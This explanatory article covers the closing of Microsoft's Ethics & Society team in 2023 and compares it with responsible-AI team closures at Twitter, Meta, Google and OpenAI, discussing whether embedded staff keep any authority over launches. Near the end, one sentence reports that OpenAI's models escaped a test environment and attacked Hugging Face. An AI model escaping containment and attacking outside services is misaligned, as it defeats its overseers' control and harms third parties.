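# Microsoft's 2023 Ethics & Society layoff and whether in-house responsible-AI teams survive

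## What Microsoft's Ethics & Society team did and how it was closed

Ethics & Society was a team of engineers, designers, researchers and philosophers at Microsoft who helped product groups apply the company's AI principles to their products. On 6 March 2023 Microsoft told the last members, about seven people, that it was eliminating the team. Platformer reported the news the following week in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which drew on interviews with current and former employees, an internal memo and a recording of a staff meeting. At the time, Microsoft was rushing to add models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to its search engine and the rest of its software. Twitter had dismissed a comparable team four months earlier, and Meta broke one up in November 2023. All three closures raise the question of whether ethics work inside a company outlasts the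 team that did it.

Companies that build AI systems employ responsible-AI teams to find out, preferably before release, whom a product might hurt and how to prevent the harm. A speech recogniser may fail on women's voices, for example, or a voice generator may let a fraudster imitate a chief executive. Some teams write rules for the whole company, while others work with designers and engineers to determine what a principle such as fairness requires of a particular product.

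Microsoft had both central responsible-AI bodies and a team that worked closer to its products. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, described the structure in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* in May 2023. Her Office of Responsible AI, which dates from 2019, writes and coordinates the company's AI rules. The Aether Committee, a body of Microsoft researchers and engineers, advises on difficult questions. Both send representatives to a Responsible AI Council chaired by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Ethics & Society was the team closer to the products, inside the engineering organisation. A former employee told Platformer that people would look at the Office's principles and say "I don't know how this applies." The team's job was to show them how, and to make rules where none existed.

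Ethics & Society was a central team, with its own manager and several product groups to serve. The alternative is embedded staff, specialists who work inside one product group and report to its managers. When a company moves from one arrangement to the other, four things can survive or disappear separately: the team; its members' jobs; the function, which is the work of finding likely harms before a launch, whoever does it; and authority, which is the power to change, delay or stop a launch. A company can dissolve a team but keep every job by transferring its members, and it can keep the function going while the people who perform it lose any power to delay or stop a launch.

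### The team's work

Mira Lane, who led the team, said on TWIML AI's *Human-Centered Design with Mira Lane* in 2019 that Microsoft's AI and Research group had wanted a design manager, and that she accepted only on the understanding that the role would include ethics. Arathi Sethumadhavan, the team's head of user research, said on The PolicyViz Podcast's *Episode #185* in 2020 that the team took its later form around April 2018 and had about 30 people.

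The team's best-known product was a card game. *Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) first described it, and the rules are simple enough that other groups have since adapted them. Players choose a product, ideally one they are working on, and list the people it affects on a whiteboard. Direct stakeholders use the product, indirect stakeholders feel its effects without using it, and excluded stakeholders cannot use it, perhaps because of a disability. Each player then draws a hand of cards that includes a star rating, a stakeholder and one of Microsoft's AI principles, such as privacy or inclusion, and writes a product review that fits the hand. In Lane's example, a player writing a one-star review of a voice-recognition system from the perspective of a woman in a car might say that she had to yell a lot and the system still did not recognise her.

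In IoF2020's *Game Rules*, a version for farming technology, one player then collects the reviews, shuffles them and deals them out again, and the players take turns reading them aloud. This lets an engineer raise a complaint without having to say who wrote it. Each rating gives the stakeholder's view, so a five-star review from a hacker is a bad sign for the product. The group then discusses which complaints keep coming up and what to do about them. Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, rebuilt the game for university students with chatbots among the players. They kept the original timings, with 10 to 15 minutes for each of four stages: identifying stakeholders, writing reviews, identifying problems and finding solutions.

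An hour of Judgment Call is unlikely to change a product. For *Power and Play* (2024), Widder, Dabbish and colleagues had 16 people from three corporate teams and one activist group play a similar game, *What Could Go Wrong?*, and interviewed them afterwards. The game broadened the conversation, but the researchers thought it unlikely to lead directly to product changes because the players returned to their usual power relations when it ended. The sample was small and the game was different, but the same limit would apply to Judgment Call. Lane also wrote in Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* that Judgment Call was no substitute for proper user research.

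The same public toolkit contained two more involved methods. In Harms Modeling, a product team goes through types of harm, from psychological distress to the erosion of democratic structures, and rates each on factors such as severity and likelihood, much as security engineers rate possible attacks. In a Community Jury, people who would be affected by a technology question its makers and work on remedies with them, in sessions of at least 90 minutes.

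How much authority these methods gave the team is harder to establish. The best evidence that it had some authority comes from Custom Voice, a service that could build a synthetic copy of a person's voice from 500 to 1,000 recorded utterances. Sethumadhavan said that the team had created a process for vetting business customers before Microsoft gave them access, and that its interviews with voice actors had informed the terms of service. One company wanted to recreate the voices of dead people. Sharon Lo, a product manager on the team, recounted in Brown Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics Team* (2020) that the team decided against it because the dead could not have consented.

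That was a real refusal, but it applied to one customer, not to a launch. Sethumadhavan also told The PolicyViz Podcast that work with a product group started with a "formal handshake" with that group's leaders, and that the team worked closely with groups where it found strong buy-in. By this description, the team's authority came largely from the people whose products it examined.

### The Bing Image Creator memo

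The team had less success with Bing Image Creator, a tool that uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to turn written descriptions into pictures. In a 2022 memo quoted by Platformer, staff reported that when they tested it with prompts containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, the results were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works." They expected artists to complain, the public to side with the artists and Microsoft's brand to suffer, and they wrote that the risk needed to be addressed before that happened. OpenAI had recently changed its terms to give users full ownership of the images they made, which the staff called ethically suspect where the system had in effect copied someone else's work.

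They proposed several safeguards, two of which Platformer described. One was to block users from putting the names of living artists in prompts. The other was to set up a marketplace where searching for an artist's name would bring up that artist's work for sale. Employees told the newsletter that Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in test countries anyway. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had prompted further work by its responsible-AI staff. Both statements can be true, since Microsoft could have made other changes and left these two out. In the reply Platformer reported, Microsoft did not specify what it had changed.

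The limited preview of Image Creator began on 20 October 2022, as Ben-Zur (2022) announced in *Our commitment to making the new Image Creator from Microsoft Bing fun*. On 21 March 2023, fifteen days after the call that ended the team, Microsoft extended the tool to Bing's chat window and the Edge browser, as it announced in *Create images with your words* (2023).

Microsoft did adopt limits on living artists' names, but they were weaker than the memo proposed. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access* quoted an early version of the tool's help page, on which Microsoft offered to let living artists report their names so that it could limit images associated with them. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* still includes the offer in 2026 and now extends it to celebrities and organisations. The memo had called for protection by default, whereas this policy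 requires artists to know about the problem and ask.

OpenAI introduced something closer to the team's proposal. *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT* states that OpenAI designed the model to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. Bing Image Creator moved to DALL-E 3 in autumn 2023, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator Users Receive Content Warning For Harmless Prompts*. However, Bloomberg Law's *Dall-E 3 Is Stoking an Artist Revolt Against AI Scraping* found that a detailed description could still evoke an artist's style without the name. About a year after the preview, Microsoft's supplier had partly fixed a problem the team had identified, but this doesn't show that the memo caused the fix.

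### From about thirty people to none

The team was shrinking by the time of the preview. It was largest in 2020, with roughly 30 people. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to roughly seven, and most of the others moved to jobs elsewhere in Microsoft. Platformer did not report the team's size just before the reorganisation, so the difference of about 23 is an upper limit on the number who transferred.

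John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the decision in the meeting whose recording Platformer obtained. He told the staff that the pressure from Scott and from Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's latest models, and the ones after them, to customers fast, so much of the team would move. One employee asked him to reconsider, acknowledging the business issues but saying that the team had always cared about Microsoft's negative effects on society, "and they are significant." Montgomery said he did not think he would, because the pressures remained the same. He denied that the team was going away and said it was "evolving," with more of the energy going into individual product teams and the "central hub" giving up some of its abilities and responsibilities.

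The reorganisation happened in October, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and before the public chatbot race that many readers took to be the reason for the closure. But Nadella had already seen OpenAI's newest model that summer and pushed every product team to adopt AI, the New York Times reported in an April 2023 article that Communications Today republished as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Months before the reorganisation, ethicists and other employees had written that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking.

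The few who stayed joined daily meetings with the group building the Bing chatbot. In a December email, Montgomery assured them that their work was still essential and that other groups would need them too. After the chatbot launched in February, they recorded further worries that users might come to depend on it, believe its wrong answers or mistake it for a person. Remaining members told Platformer that there were too few of them to carry out their plans. On 6 March, Montgomery called them to a video meeting for a "business critical update" and told them that the team was closing after all.

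The common summary, that Microsoft laid off its whole ethics team, is therefore accurate only for what was left of the team in March. Most of the reduction had come five months earlier, mainly through transfers that kept people employed but dismantled the central team. Later accounts treated the two steps as one. Mackie (2023), in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*, wrote that Microsoft had cut the team to get OpenAI's models to customers sooner, and credited Montgomery with that explanation. Montgomery had said something similar in October, but about the transfers. Platformer published no recorded reason for the March decision, which it described as part of the 10,000 job cuts then under way across the company.

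### Crampton's account and the employees'

Crampton gave Microsoft's fullest explanation two months after the closure. She said that in 2022 the company had invested in the team behind the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and had moved former Ethics & Society members into user-research and design teams that needed their expertise. It then made "the hard decision to wind down the remainder," which affected seven people. Her reason was that Microsoft had learned that no single team or discipline could meet its objectives, and had borrowed a model from its work on privacy, security and accessibility, with senior leaders responsible for AI ethics in each core business group.

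Crampton and Platformer agree almost entirely on the sequence of events: most members moved in 2022, about seven remained, those seven lost their team in March 2023, and the Office of Responsible AI continued. They disagree about the motive. Crampton did not mention speed when discussing the team, and she did not address the recording. Her explanation and Montgomery's are compatible, since an executive in a hurry may also believe that ethics specialists do more good inside product groups. But Montgomery named pressure from the top as the cause while speaking privately to the people affected, before anyone outside had asked. His statement is better evidence about the October decision than a public explanation seven months later. The only evidence about the motive for the March decision is Crampton's account and the wider layoffs.

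The recording and the quoted memo are the strongest evidence against Microsoft. Much of the rest comes from unnamed sources, and the company has responded to several of their claims.

| Claim | Who made it | Microsoft's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft adopted neither the block on artists' names nor the marketplace | Unnamed employees, to Platformer | It modified the tool before launch |
| The closure left a gap in the design of AI products and exposed people to risk | One unnamed employee, to Platformer | It had increased the number of people in product teams and in the Office who answer for its principles |
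| Leaders lost interest in the team's long-term thinking as the race to ship sped up | Unnamed team members, to Platformer | Its overall investment in responsibility work was rising |
| Ethics experts on the Bing chatbot got no answers about OpenAI's training data | Three unnamed people, in the Times article in Communications Today | Key people had access to the data, Crampton said |
| Microsoft did not enforce the Office's guidelines consistently | Five unnamed current and former employees, in the same article | Its commitment "remains steadfast," Crampton said |

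These people had jobs or references to protect, so their anonymity is not a reason to disbelieve them, and several of them agreed with one another. But they were describing the loss of their own team or the overruling of their own advice, and an outsider cannot check most of what they said. Microsoft's answers are no easier to check, and the last one does not address the claim.

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin who had no job at stake, told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that Microsoft had spread ethical principles across its organisation. She believed the company had meant it, but said the arrangement was probably not stable in the long term without the extra central team. Under Crampton's model, the Office still reviews sensitive uses of AI from outside the product groups. But if a former Ethics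 & Society member who moved to a design or research team now thinks a product should wait, they must first persuade a manager in the group that wants to ship it.

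## How the closures at Twitter and Meta compare

On 3 November 2022, about a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dismissed all but one member of its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team. The team was unrelated to the company Meta, which broke up two of its own teams in 2022 and 2023.

### What Twitter's META team did

Twitter's META team studied the company's algorithms and published the results, even embarrassing ones. Its best-known project began after Colin Madland, a PhD student, pointed out in September 2020 that Twitter's automatic cropping of photo previews favoured his white face over a Black colleague's. Other users then ran their own tests. The cropping tool used a model trained on records of where people look in pictures. The model scored points across each photo by how likely they were to draw the eye, and the tool cropped around the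 highest-scoring point.

In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) tested Twitter's cropping model on photographs of celebrities in four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They drew one photo at random from each of two groups, joined the photos side by side and recorded which one contained the point the model scored highest. They did this 10,000 times for each of the six pairs of groups. An unbiased model would select each group about half the time. Twitter's model selected women more often than men and, by a smaller margin, white people more often than Black people. It selected white women over Black men 63.5% of the time, with a margin of error of one percentage point.

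The preference for white men over Black men reversed when the researchers scored the photos separately instead of joining them. They suspected that light skin stood out more against the dark backgrounds common in the photos, but they called this speculative. They found little support for another complaint, that the tool cropped to women's bodies. It cropped away from the head in at most 3 in 100 photos of either sex, because of details such as the number on a sports jersey.

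Yee and her co-authors advised Twitter to drop this kind of cropping rather than retrain the model until the percentages evened out. They argued that retraining would still give users no say in how a crop presented them. Twitter dropped it in stages. In May 2021 it began showing standard-shaped photos uncropped in its mobile feed, and in September a spokesperson called the rest "a work in progress" in Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021). By November Twitter had announced that it would stop cropping photos in previews, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*.

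In between, Twitter (2021) opened the cropping code to outsiders from 30 July to 6 August 2021 and offered prizes for finding biases the team had missed. Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws, and Rumman Chowdhury, the team's director, wanted to do the same for bias. The prizes ranged from $500 to $3,500 and totalled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). About 32 entries arrived, most in the last few hours. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych of the Swiss university EPFL, showed that the model favoured young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it rarely chose people in wheelchairs and that it preferred English text to Arabic in memes.

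Scoring the entries was harder than scoring security flaws, because people disagree about what counts as a harm. The rules gave extra points for problems that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this steered entrants away from small groups, such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harms.

The team's largest published study concerned politics. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the old feed, which showed tweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared those users with a 4% sample of everyone else. They looked at tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between 1 April and 15 August 2020. Their measure was an amplification ratio:

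amplification = (share of the personalised group who saw the tweets ÷ share of the chronological group who saw them) − 1

A result of 0% means that ranking made no difference, and 100% means that it doubled the audience. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream right-wing party gained more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada, where the result was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference was statistically significant in every country except Germany. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

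Individual politicians' ratios had no significant link with their party, but the parties' combined ratios did. Both can be true because the combined figure counts each reader once, so two politicians whose extra readers are the same people add less to their party's reach than two with separate audiences.

The experiment probably understated the effect, because users on the chronological feed still saw tweets that others had found through the ranked feed and shared. It also could not show why the right gained more. Chowdhury and Jutta Williams, the team's product lead, told Platformer that the cause might be the algorithm or how users behaved. If right-wing politicians simply drew more comments, it wasn't clear what Twitter should change.

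These projects earned the team a strong reputation outside the company. Ali Alkhatib, then director of the Center for Applied Data Ethics at the University of San Francisco, taught its work in his classes. The team's authority within Twitter is less certain. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, said in WIRED's *Elon Musk Has Fired Twitter’s ‘Ethical AI’ Team* that any internal impact was "hard to discern from the outside." The cropping change is good evidence that the team could change a product, but it came after a public outcry. The bounty depended on support from the chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, and the chief executive, Jack Dorsey. Williams found that mentioning Agrawal's backing helped to clear internal obstacles, but a team that relies on executives' support is vulnerable when those executives change.

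### The dismissal at Twitter

Twitter's executives changed in late October 2022. On the evening of 3 November, Chowdhury posted a screenshot suggesting that she had lost access to her work email. Kristian Lum, a researcher on the team, wrote that Twitter had let go "the entire META team minus one." Gizmodo (2022) found posts from about half a dozen dismissed members but did not give a total. Twitter also disbanded its human rights team. In an email to its roughly 7,500 employees, the company described the cuts as an effort "to place Twitter on a healthy path" and did not single out any team's work.

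The team knew that Musk intended to eliminate it and hurried to publish months of research on AI ethics and disinformation in the weeks before the takeover, according to WIRED's reporting as summarised by Bove (2023) in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*. Former employees said they had also been working on new research into political bias that could have helped platforms avoid unfairly penalising particular viewpoints. Chowdhury later told WIRED that the staff had been "rightfully worried" about the change of leadership. In remarks that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reprinted, she complained that people mistook scientific work on ethics for part of a "woke liberal agenda."

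That suggests political hostility as a motive, but it is her interpretation, and Musk had publicly argued for one of the team's aims, making Twitter's algorithm more transparent. Futurism's *Shooting Feet* pointed out that the team was working on this when it was dismissed.

Outsiders continued some of the research. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared users' ranked and chronological timelines and found that the algorithm amplified Musk's account far more than any other. But outsiders were losing access too. According to a WIRED report listed by Platformer, by March 2023 Twitter was charging at least $42,000 a month for a data service that many academics had relied on, more than most of them could afford.

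### Meta's two teams

Meta's first closure came before Twitter's. In September 2022 it disbanded Responsible Innovation, a team of about two dozen engineers, ethics specialists and others who looked for possible harms in new products and features. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, set up the team in 2018 and publicly praised its work a year before it closed. Meta said it would reassign most of the members but did not guarantee everyone a new job (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). In March 2023 the company told Bove that most of them still worked there, directly with product teams.

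Meta's Responsible AI team was a separate group that declined more slowly. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost* reports that the team started with 30 people in 2020, grew to nearly 40 and was down to about 25 by October 2023. These figures are approximate at best, because Benzinga used AI tools to help summarize Business Insider's reporting. After AI group head Jerome Pesenti left, Meta merged the team with one working on social impact and then cut staff. In 2022, Meta had also begun spreading responsible-AI work among its product groups.

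The team's purpose narrowed at the same time. One insider described the new task as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again." Pesenti thought the shift to compliance was reasonable, though he acknowledged that not everyone agreed. The team still published more than 20 "system cards," which explain to the public how Facebook and Instagram recommend content, but some colleagues thought it took too long to produce them.

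In November 2023 Meta broke up what was left of its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to its generative AI product group, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill promised that the company would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development" and that the former members would keep supporting such work across the company. International Business Times UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* (2023) also cited Business Insider's earlier report that layoffs had left "a shell of a team" with little control over its own actions. If that report is right, the team lost its manager and its name in November but not much authority, because it already had little.

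| | Twitter's META team | Microsoft's Ethics & Society | Meta's Responsible AI team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | November 2022 | October 2022 to March 2023 | November 2023 |
| Size | No total reported | About 30 in 2020, seven at the end | Nearly 40 at its peak, about 25 a month before the end |
| Place in the company | Central research team | Central team in the AI engineering organisation | Central team, merged with a social-impact team |
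| Trigger | New owner | Rush to ship OpenAI's models, then company-wide layoffs | Reorganisation around generative AI |
| Dismissal or transfer | Dismissal of all but one | Transfer of most, dismissal of the last seven | Transfer, after earlier layoffs |
| Stated reason | The company's health | Speed in private, shared responsibility in public | Focus on generative AI, with a promise of continued investment |
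| What remained | One member | Office of Responsible AI and former members in other groups | Former members in product and infrastructure groups |

Twitter lost nearly all the people who did its responsible-AI work, while most of those at Microsoft and Meta stayed but worked under managers with products to build. In 2021 Platformer had warned that teams like Twitter's were fragile and might gradually shrink through budget cuts or be eliminated in a reorganisation. That describes what happened at Meta and Microsoft better than at Twitter, where a new owner cut the team in one evening.

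### The AI race and the cost cuts

Many commentators blamed the race to release generative AI. Jevin West of the University of Washington said that companies in such a tight race "probably don't want teams slowing them down" (Duffy 2023, *‘It’s an especially bad time’*). This was an outsider's guess, but John Montgomery's recorded explanation of the October transfers is direct evidence for it at Microsoft.

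The AI race explains the closures at Meta less well. Meta was adding generative AI to its messaging apps in 2023 and sent most of the Responsible AI team to the group building such products, so the race largely explains where people went. But it doesn't explain the earlier decline, because the turn to compliance began in 2022, and Meta disbanded Responsible Innovation almost three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

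Musk dismissed Twitter's responsible-AI team almost four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, while cutting about half the company's staff, so competition with ChatGPT does not explain that closure. Reports that he was recruiting people to build a rival chatbot came only in 2023.

Cost-cutting is the obvious alternative explanation for the closures. Technology companies laid off more than 300,000 people between the start of 2022 and March 2023, by Bove's count. Only dozens of those laid off at the largest companies were responsible-AI staff, according to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*. When Meta disbanded Responsible Innovation, it had just reported its first fall in revenue as a public company, and its shares had lost more than half their value that year. Microsoft attributed the layoffs that ended Ethics & Society to the economic downturn, according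 to International Business Times' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs*.

The cuts also reached researchers who did not work on ethics. VentureBeat reported that when Meta laid off 11,000 people in November 2022, it let go an entire 50-person machine-learning research team called Probability, whose members worked on subjects such as chip design and ranking. Since Meta was willing to cut these researchers to save money, it could have dismissed its ethicists for the same reason rather than out of hostility to ethics.

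Cost-cutting can explain the dismissals at Twitter and the seven at Microsoft, and perhaps the layoffs that shrank Meta's Responsible AI team. It does not explain Microsoft's October reorganisation or Meta's in November 2023 well, because the companies kept most of the people and changed what they worked on, and transferring staff saves no salaries. The race for generative AI better explains those two moves, although moving existing staff may also have spared the companies some hiring.

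Cost-cutting also doesn't explain why managers chose these teams. Twitter kept about half its workforce but only one member of its META team, and in December 2022 it dismissed about 30 more people, half of them from its global policy team, according to Robison (2022). Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, suggested to Duffy that executives had grown tired of paying for safety work while critics kept attacking them. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, thought that Twitter's cuts had "provided cover" for other companies. But Meta had disbanded Responsible Innovation and Microsoft had broken up most of Ethics & Society before Musk dismissed anyone, so Twitter's example could have influenced only the later cuts, including those of the last seven people on Microsoft's team.

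Duffy also raised the lack of new American laws as a reason companies felt free to cut. Meta's behaviour is consistent with that. When its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced another round of layoffs in March 2023, he promised that the company would keep meeting its "critical and legal obligations," and by then the Responsible AI team was shifting towards the work that the law required.

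## Does the work survive when the team is broken up?

Microsoft and Meta both said other groups would continue the work of the teams they had broken up. Critics doubted this, and the debate resumed in 2026, when Google and OpenAI reorganized their safety staff.

### The case for each arrangement

The companies argue that specialists placed in product teams can catch problems earlier and cover more products than a central team can. Ethics & Society started work with a product group only after agreeing terms with its leaders, and by then the designers might have settled the main features. A specialist who sits with the designers can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. A large company also builds far more AI products than a small team can examine. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency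 Report* (2026). If Ethics & Society had kept its 30 people, each would have had more than 80 of these to examine, or about three every fortnight.

Microsoft's precedents are privacy and security. Its engineers are expected to do much of their own security work, including threat modelling, or working out in advance how an attacker could abuse a design. When the company extended threat modelling to AI agents, more than 3,000 engineers came to its workshops. A central team could write such a method but could never apply it to every product. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) makes the general claim that responsible AI "has to be embedded in development processes."

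The security precedent supports less than the companies claim. Microsoft also has a central AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, so even its model for embedding includes specialists who don't report to the product manager. Security staff also have an easier case to make, because almost everyone at a company agrees that a stolen customer database is a failure, while people can disagree in good faith about whether an image generator wrongs the painters it imitates.

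Critics argue that an embedded specialist who wants a delay has to ask the person who influences their pay and promotion to miss a target. The head of a central team can take the same objection to an executive above both groups. Critics also worry about harms that no single product group can see. A voice-copying service and a tool that writes personalised emails might each pass review, yet together enable convincing fraud.

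Both sides can accept that embedded staff can do useful work and that a manager with a deadline can ignore them. The factual dispute is whether the function continues after the team has gone and whether anyone outside the product group keeps authority over launches. Companies have published a good deal about the function but very little about that authority.

### Microsoft's staff numbers

Two months after the closure, Natasha Crampton wrote for Microsoft that nearly 350 people there worked on responsible AI. Of these, 129 did so full-time, and the rest did so as a core part of their jobs. The seven people who lost their team in March 2023 would have made up about 2% of that total.

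The total then grew to over 400 by the end of 2023, with more than half working full-time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). That means there were at least 200 full-time staff, an increase of at least 50% in about eight months. This growth suggests that Microsoft was not giving up on the work.

However, the additions included existing employees as well as new hires, and the published totals do not separate them, so a designer whose duties changed counts the same as a specialist hired from outside. The total also covers people in policy, research, engineering and sales, whose work may have little in common with that of Ethics & Society. It may also include former members of the team who moved to design groups. If so, the count would not have fallen to reflect the loss of their old team.

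Outsiders have had trouble checking responsible-AI staffing figures before. In 2021 Google promised to double its AI ethics research staff. A researcher who had worked on AI ethics there told Tech Brew (2022) that this "definitely hasn't happened." Marian Croak, the Google executive who had announced the plan, replied that the teams were still growing.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, tried to put Microsoft's number in proportion. Center for AI Policy's *Who’s Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) estimated that at most 4% of the company's AI staff worked on responsibility. The calculation was simple:

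300 full-time equivalents ÷ 7,133 AI employees ≈ 4.2%

Both inputs are weak. The 300 was a guess. It would be right if 200 people worked full-time and 200 half-time, but Microsoft published neither the exact split nor the hours. The 7,133 came from the data company glass.ai and dated from March 2023, nine months before the staff count. The Center assumed this number had since grown, which would lower the percentage. The two groups may not match either, since a lawyer or salesperson in Microsoft's responsible-AI total might not count as an AI employee. Using only the 129 full-time staff of May 2023 gives 1.8%, and using all 400 people gives 5.6%. Even a precise percentage would be hard to interpret without some idea of how many people the work requires.

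The Center's other criticism is more useful because it concerns what the responsible-AI staff did. In its first transparency report, published in May 2024, Microsoft counted an Excel add-in that helps users assess AI-written code as responsible-AI work, along with research on when programmers find code suggestions most helpful. The Center thought this was closer to market research than to safety research. The criticism is a little unfair, because helping users catch bad code prevents some harm, but it shows how broad the category is. A company can expand its responsible-AI staff while fewer people ask whom a product might harm.

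### What Microsoft's review counts measure

By 2026 Microsoft was emphasising reviews. The Office of Responsible AI examines "Sensitive Uses", meaning systems that could affect a person's legal status or life chances, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. It has handled just over 1,900 such cases since 2019, including more than 450, or nearly a quarter, from July 2025 to June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar systems, and nearly 30% were products built for particular customers.

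The nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews are a broader and probably lighter check. An employee answers a few factual questions about a planned release, and an internal tool sets requirements based on the release's risk. Microsoft describes the cases as submissions for expert guidance. The deepest testing is much rarer, with just over 100 AI Red Team operations in 2025. That is about one for every 25 reviews, although the two figures cover different twelve-month periods.

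These numbers are good evidence that the function continues. Microsoft routinely reviews products before launch, and the reviews now cover far more products than Ethics & Society could. Staff outside the product groups also take part. Crampton reports to Brad Smith, not to anyone who runs a product.

It is less clear that the routine covers the same questions. Microsoft's own image model, MAI-Image-2, now runs in Bing Image Creator, the product that Ethics & Society warned about in 2022. According to the company's case study, the model's developers identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks. That list does not include the imitation of living artists, which was the subject of the Ethics & Society memo. Microsoft's offer to limit pictures associated with an artist's name suggests that it may handle this risk elsewhere. But artists are indirect stakeholders, the kind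 of people Judgment Call was meant to bring to a designer's attention.

The review counts show almost nothing about how much authority the reviewers have. Microsoft would report the same total whether reviewers approved all 450 Sensitive Uses cases without changes or stopped 50 of them, and its description of the release process does not say how many launches they changed, delayed or refused. The total could also rise because the company was building more AI products. Microsoft's description of the people who do the work gives no headcount, so readers cannot tell whether staff numbers have kept pace with the reviews.

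The number of refusals alone would not show how much power the Office has. A powerful Office might rarely refuse anything if product groups drop bad ideas because they expect it to object. An outsider would also need to know how often reviewers asked for changes, how often they got them, and who decided when a product group disagreed. Microsoft could publish this information without naming any products.

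Microsoft's Responsible AI Council meets quarterly and consists of corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. An objection that reaches the council is heard by people who can stop a launch, but many of them also have products to sell. Below them, "champions" in the product groups help colleagues follow the rules day to day. Microsoft also updated its whistleblower policy in the past year to cover concerns about AI, which gives employees a way around their own managers, though few will use it to argue that a feature needs another month of testing.

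### Google's two moves

Google has moved some responsible-AI staff closer to model development and others into a central organisation. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that responsible-AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." This was the companies' usual argument for embedding, but Google moved the teams as groups rather than scattering them among product managers. Pichai also wrote that Google had recently placed other responsibility teams in a central Trust and Safety organisation.

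In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google planned to move about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, its lobbying and public policy division. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's summary, *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, the team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect their users. Some members feared that the move would compromise the independence of their research. They also expected to see less of the work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, and so miss the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

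Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products." This argument for centralising is somewhat at odds with Pichai's 2024 memo, in which he said the benefit came from being near the model builders. Both benefits may exist, but Google did not explain why being near other responsibility staff had become more important by 2026.

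The staff's objections also complicate the critics' position. Critics want safety teams to be independent of product managers, and global affairs offers that because it does not build models. But these employees wanted to stay near the people whose work they examined, because testers who don't know what developers are changing can't know what to test. They also had reason to worry about their new managers, since a division that presents the company to governments may dislike research that makes a model look dangerous, just as a product group may dislike research that delays a model.

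The move was part of a wider reorganisation. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence from the rest of Google, after Demis Hassabis stepped down as its chief executive without a successor. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the changes were planned for early September. No public source confirms that the team's move took effect, so its consequences for testing are unknown.

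### OpenAI's Preparedness team and the shelved model

OpenAI dissolved two safety teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024. It later dissolved a third, Mission Alignment, and transferred its seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A fourth team, Preparedness, is the most important case for launches. It assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain those risks. Whether OpenAI closed it is disputed.

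The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), summarising the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* relied on the same Financial Times report, so it is not independent confirmation.

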